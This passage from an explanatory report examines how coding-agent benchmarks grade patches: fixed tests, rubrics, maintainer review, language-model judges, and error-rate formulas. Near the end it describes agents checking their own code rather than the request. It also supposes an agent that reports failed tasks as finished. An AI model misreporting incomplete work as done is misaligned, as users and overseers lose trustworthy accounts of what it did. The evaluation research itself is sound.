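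The verifier was fairly consistent across repeated runs, with all 32 verdicts agreeing for 88.8% of patches. But its accuracy varied with the other patches in the group, rising to nearly 90% when they were all very similar or all very different. An agent's leaderboard score could therefore depend on which competitors' patches were grouped with its own.

Xu, Tan and colleagues used R4P to train an agent without running any tests, and the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10 points to 26.2%. R4P takes less than a second per patch, compared with an average of 50 seconds for testing, so it can supply far more training feedback, even if some of it is wrong. The researchers don't propose it as a replacement for good tests.

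*Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) describes a verifier with more information. It can explore the whole project and read the reference patch and the fail-to-pass tests, but it doesn't run the tests. This saves the work of setting up old software, but someone still has to write the tests.

### Using rubrics alongside tests

Tests can't measure whether code is readable or fits the rest of a project. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, maintainers reviewed agents' patches that had passed the tests and rejected many of them. METR assumed that maintainers would also reject every patch that failed the tests. That assumption is doubtful because OpenAI found overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified.

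FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, is meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 projects. Each task took a maintainer more than 40 hours to prepare. The maintainer writes a rubric of weighted criteria and marks some as blockers. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

Programs check most of the properties they can measure, including how the code behaves, how large the change is and whether the agent's own tests fail on the old code. A language model judges qualities such as readability. If the agent's names or error messages differ from those the tests expect, another model can adjust the tests to match. Unlike Senior SWE-Bench's validation agent, this model starts from an existing test or program and changes only what it needs to.

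One FrontierCode task requires adding a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints warnings and using it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output is identical, but the patch fails a blocker. The maintainer has good reason to reject it, because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` would affect only the first line. The patch would have passed an ordinary test of the output, so here the rubric measures how easy the code will be to maintain.

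The maintainers check for false acceptances by trying to pass with deliberately bad solutions, and for false rejections by writing valid alternatives. They also write four solutions of varying quality to see whether the rubric ranks them sensibly. Cognition reports an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but describes it in one place as fewer false acceptances and in another as fewer errors of both kinds. Outsiders can't check either claim because the tasks are private.

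*SWE Atlas* uses rubrics to score work that ordinary SWE-bench tasks exclude. Engineers wrote 124 questions about how a codebase works, 90 test-writing tasks and 70 refactoring tasks. Answers to the questions have no code to run, so *SWE Atlas* uses a rubric to score whether the explanation is right. Refactoring tasks don't need a fail-to-pass test, because tests check that the program still behaves as before and the rubric covers whether the code is better organised.

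Scores can depend heavily on how strict the quality criteria are. In Senior SWE-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 met the correctness requirements in 61.8% of attempts, but met both the correctness and quality requirements in only 39.3%, so the quality checks removed more than a third of its correct solutions. In CropChat, quality checks removed only 2.1% of the solutions that passed the tests. The tasks and the standards both differ, and neither figure shows which standard is closer to a maintainer's.

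Some evidence suggests that people accept the criteria themselves. Engineers who reviewed rubrics for tasks from their own company's records endorsed at least 97% of the criteria in each of Lu, Zeng and colleagues' three categories. But people can accept a criterion and still disagree with how a model applies it. Ehrenberg says that Senior SWE-Bench's judges agree well with expert annotators, but gives no figure. When the benchmark's team replaced its single judge with two models and averaged their scores, the scores fell by about 4%.

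### Fixed tests or graders that adapt?

Fixed tests let other researchers repeat a result and check it for errors. UTBoost and SWE-ABS could find wrong patches on SWE-bench Verified because both the original tests and the agents' patches were available. Private tasks reduce this advantage. Vrdoljak and colleagues keep 76 of their 100 tasks private to prevent memorisation, so outsiders can inspect the graders for only 24.

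A repeatable verdict can still be wrong. The unfair tests for `pylint-4551` reject a helper function with another name every time, while an adaptive grader could accept it. Such a grader may also make random errors, but a builder can detect many of them by grading the same patch several times. A mistaken assumption applied to every patch is harder to detect, because repeated runs will give the same verdict.

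Adaptive tests also make comparisons between agents less exact. Suppose two agents add currency conversion to the shop library, one as a function and the other as a method of a price object. The validation agent has to write different scripts for the two designs, and might test rounding in only one. Saving the scripts would let other researchers run both sets of checks on both designs after changing a few names.

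For a bug in an existing function such as `parse_price`, there is little reason to accept the uncertainty of adaptive tests, because the function's name is already known and a fixed test can check it without extra instructions to the agent. A new feature has no agreed names yet, so a builder who wants fixed tests has to specify the names in the task, as SWE-Bench Pro does, or test the feature through existing parts of the program. If neither is possible without removing the design work that the task is meant to measure, adaptive tests are the better choice, provided that people check a sample of the verdicts.

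## Does the source of the checks change what a score says about an agent?

Yes, a different source of checks can change both the score and the ability it measures. When METR asked maintainers to review patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, the agents' scores fell by about 24 percentage points. The tasks and patches were the same, so the drop came from replacing the tests with maintainers' review. Scores from different benchmarks are harder to compare because the tasks usually change along with the checks.

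### How grading errors affect a score

An agent's pass rate includes correct patches and incorrect ones that the tests accept by mistake. Let $c$ be the share of the agent's patches that are correct, $r$ the false-rejection rate and $a$ the false-acceptance rate. The tests pass a share $1-r$ of the correct patches and a share $a$ of the incorrect ones, so the observed pass rate is

$$s = c(1-r) + (1-c)a$$

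Lu and colleagues published enough data to answer this question for GPT-5.6 Terra on two benchmarks. Deng and colleagues used developers' tests in SWE-Bench Pro, while engineers wrote DeepSWE's checks of what Epoch AI calls "observable behavior". Terra made 150 attempts at 50 tasks from each benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra labelled every patch as correct or incorrect. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

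| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 80 | 18 |
| Correct patches that failed | 26 | 5 |
| Incorrect patches that passed | 28 | 26 |
| All patches that passed | 82 (54.7%) | 39 (26.0%) |
| Wrong verdicts | 54 (36.0%) | 31 (20.7%) |

On SWE-Bench Pro, $c$ is about 53%, $r$ is 32.5% and $a$ is 40.0%, so

$$s = 0.533 \times 0.675 + 0.467 \times 0.400 \approx 0.547$$

Terra's score is within two points of its share of correct patches because the 26 false rejections and 28 false acceptances nearly cancel out. The score is therefore a good estimate of how often Terra succeeded, but it is a poor way to tell which attempts succeeded, since about a third of the patches that passed were wrong.

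On DeepSWE, $c$ is 12%, $r$ is 27.8% and $a$ is 19.7%:

$$s = 0.12 \times 0.722 + 0.88 \times 0.197 \approx 0.260$$

DeepSWE's checks made fewer mistakes, yet Terra's score is more than double its share of correct patches. The checks accepted 26 (20%) of Terra's 132 incorrect patches, twice the number of correct patches they accepted. More accurate tests can therefore give a less accurate score when most of an agent's patches are wrong.

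The formula can also be written as

$$s = a + c(1-r-a)$$

Test errors shrink the difference between two agents' scores. With the error rates from SWE-Bench Pro, an agent that is correct 20% of the time scores 45.5%, and one that is correct 80% of the time scores 62.0%, so a 60-point difference in correctness becomes a 16.5-point difference in score. With DeepSWE's error rates, the difference in score would be 31.5 points.

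These examples use the same error rates for every agent, which can't be quite right. With a false-rejection rate of 32.5%, even a perfect agent would score only 67.5%, but the best model had passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks by July 2026. Either the 50 sampled tasks had unusually strict tests, or the tests falsely reject the best models' solutions much less often than Terra's.

The samples are also small. DeepSWE's false-rejection rate comes from 18 correct patches, 5 of which failed. If the patches were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 51%. The sample includes repeated attempts at the same task, which makes the rate even more uncertain.

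These calculations may rely on inaccurate labels. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models to review finished code, and GPT-6 Astra did barely better than chance. It accepted 40% of the wrong implementations and rejected 58% of the correct ones. Lu and colleagues used a different labelling procedure, so these error rates may not apply to their data. But if Astra was also too strict in labelling their data, Terra solved more than 12% of the DeepSWE tasks, and the score exaggerated its success by less than calculated.

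The benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as in the source of their tests, so the difference between 54.7% and 26.0% can't be attributed to the source. Cuadron and Gupta list about 700 changed lines per solution for DeepSWE and 170 for SWE-Bench Pro. If the labels are right, the gap in correct patches was 41 points, and grading errors reduced it to 29.

Lu and colleagues' comparison of their first and revised tests for CropChat is better evidence of how changing the tests can affect results, because both sets graded the same 87 patches from each model. The revised tests more than doubled Terra's score and raised GPT-5.5's from 16.1% to 41.4%, but the ranking stayed the same, with Terra ahead both times.

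### What different tests reward

Developers write tests to validate one specific change, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes, so their tests can reward an agent for matching details that the task never mentions. Suppose two agents each write correct patches for half of their tasks, and the tests accept 20% of incorrect patches from both. One agent often guesses the developer's choices, so the tests reject only 10% of its correct patches, compared with 40% of the other agent's. The formula gives them scores of 55% and 40%, although their code works equally often.

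An agent that guesses well by following a project's naming conventions deserves some credit, but an agent that remembers the published fix gets the same credit.

Tests of behaviour that the task describes, which both DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro aim for, reward something closer to following instructions.

Benchmarks also differ in how much they check for damage to existing features. Cuadron and Gupta found that 97.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks have at least one pass-to-pass test, and the median task has 50. In SWE-Bench Pro's public set, only 49.1% of tasks have any. On the remaining tasks, an agent could break an existing feature and still get full credit, unless the break also made a fail-to-pass test fail.

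This difference arose between two benchmarks that both use developers' tests. What a score measures therefore depends on which of a project's tests the benchmark builder chose to run, as well as on who wrote them.

### Would maintainers accept the patches that pass?

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of SWE-bench Verified's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 tasks, without being told who had written each patch. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests and asked them not to object if a patch came without new tests.

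Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with decisions their project made years ago. To allow for this, METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 points below the test scores, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjusted figure is fairer to the agents, but it could still overstate the gap if maintainers recognised some human patches from their own projects and accepted them for that reason.

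The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether pytest has higher standards or the reviewer was unusually strict.

Maintainers rejected some patches for faults that better tests could have caught, such as failing to fix the reported problem or breaking other code. They rejected others for poor code quality, including wordy code and disregard for the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. Many of the additional passing patches fell short only on quality.

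METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model's chance of success falls to 50%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. These figures are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks, but the large difference between them is a good reason not to read a test score as the share of a developer's work that an agent can finish.

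It is less clear whether the choice of judge changes the apparent speed of progress. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues. Only one issue had a valid patch among them, and correcting for this rate hardly changed the results. However, METR did not choose the patches at random.

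The agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a review, whereas a human contributor normally could. Many of the rejected patches might have needed only small changes. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

### Can a language model apply the same standard?

Lu and colleagues added a quality check to their tests in SessionFarmer. A language model reads each patch three times and gives it 0, 1 or 2 each for clarity, design and fit with the rest of the project. A 0 means the patch has a fault serious enough to block a merge. To pass, a patch needs a median total of at least 3 out of 6 and can't receive a 0 on the same criterion in more than one reading.

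This check rejected 50 of the 2,423 attempts (2.1%) that passed the tests on CropChat's public projects. On tasks from one company's code, it rejected 13 of 103 (12.6%). Lu and colleagues suggest that the company's stricter rules for organising code explain the difference.

The choice of model doesn't explain the gap between the public and company figures. The public figure combines four models and the company figure covers only Terra, but the published percentages imply that the check rejected about 10 of Terra's 574 passing attempts on CropChat, or 1.7%. However, 10 of the 13 rejections on the company's code came from attempts made with OpenCode, one of the three programs that Lu and colleagues used to run Terra as an agent. With the other two, the check rejected 3 of 67 passing attempts, or 4.5%. The comparison is also limited because all the company's tasks come from a single codebase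 and each task has its own quality criteria.

These rejection rates are far lower than METR's, but the two studies used different tasks, models and standards. Lu and colleagues' criteria don't cover unrelated extra changes or protection against errors beyond what the task requires, though a maintainer might care about both. Lu and colleagues also dropped 34 of 309 candidate tasks because their reference patches failed the quality check. This probably excluded some of the strictest criteria before any agent was graded.

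A model judge can also be strict about trivial matters. In one CropChat task, GPT-5.5 redesigned a home page and passed every test, but it put some closing brackets on a new line where the project's formatting settings kept them on the same line. The judge gave the patch a 0 for fit with the project in all three readings, so the attempt failed. The patch did break the project's rules, but the project's automatic formatter would probably have fixed it.

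### What happens when nobody checks the work?

Most coding benchmarks grade a patch and then move on to an unrelated task. In ordinary development, the next change builds on the last one, including any mistakes in it. Cuadron and Gupta created BOBA-Bench to measure how well agents cope with this. It contains 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests, taken from the histories of 140 Python projects.

The agent handles each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it left after the previous request. Hidden tests check the code after each request, but the agent never sees the results. The agent completes a chain if the final code passes all the hidden tests.

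On average, the ten agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of the chains. Much of that drop occurs because small chances of failure add up over a chain. An agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each request would complete 20 in a row about 36% of the time ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). In BOBA-Bench, agents got through 39% of chains without missing a request or breaking a test that had passed. The 51% figure is higher because it includes chains in which an agent later repaired its mistakes.

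The single-request figure may also be slightly too high. It comes from points in the chains where an agent had completed all the earlier requests, with retries allowed up to a limit, so it probably leaves out some of the hardest parts of the benchmark.

A better comparison keeps the request the same and changes only the starting code. For three models, Cuadron and Gupta took requests that came right after an unnoticed mistake and had the same model attempt them from the developers' code.

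| Model | Failed from the developers' code | Failed after an unnoticed mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Claude Fable 5 is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two differences are clear. When all the earlier work had passed its tests, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers', with an average difference of one point, so agents' code was not generally harder to build on.

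The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions, but submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests almost as often as submissions overall (8.3% compared with 8.6%). Cuadron and Gupta conclude that the agents tested what they had written instead of what they had been asked to write.

In one chain, GPT-5.6 had to change some decorators (code that wraps a function to alter what it does) that it had added in a conversation it could no longer see. It saw in the project's history that the decorators were new, decided that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve", and redesigned them. This broke two tests from an earlier request.

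An ordinary benchmark score doesn't measure whether an agent can detect its own failures. Suppose one agent solves 95% of its tasks and warns the user about the other 5%, while another solves the same tasks but reports all of them as finished. They get the same score, but the first is much safer to leave unsupervised.

BOBA-Bench also has the problems of developers' tests. Every request had to come with tests, and language models wrote the task descriptions from them. A model re-examined 1,733 doubtful cases among the 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795 to tests that were stricter than the description or conflicted with it. One unfair test can fail an entire chain, so 51% may understate how often the agents did what they were asked. Cuadron and Gupta also had to remove 14 chains because a hidden test depended on the agent having implemented an earlier request the same way the developer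 did.

Telling agents only that outside verification had failed, and giving them one chance to repair each failed request, raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%. But some repairs caused new damage, and the share of chains in which an agent broke a passing test rose by 3 to 9 points.
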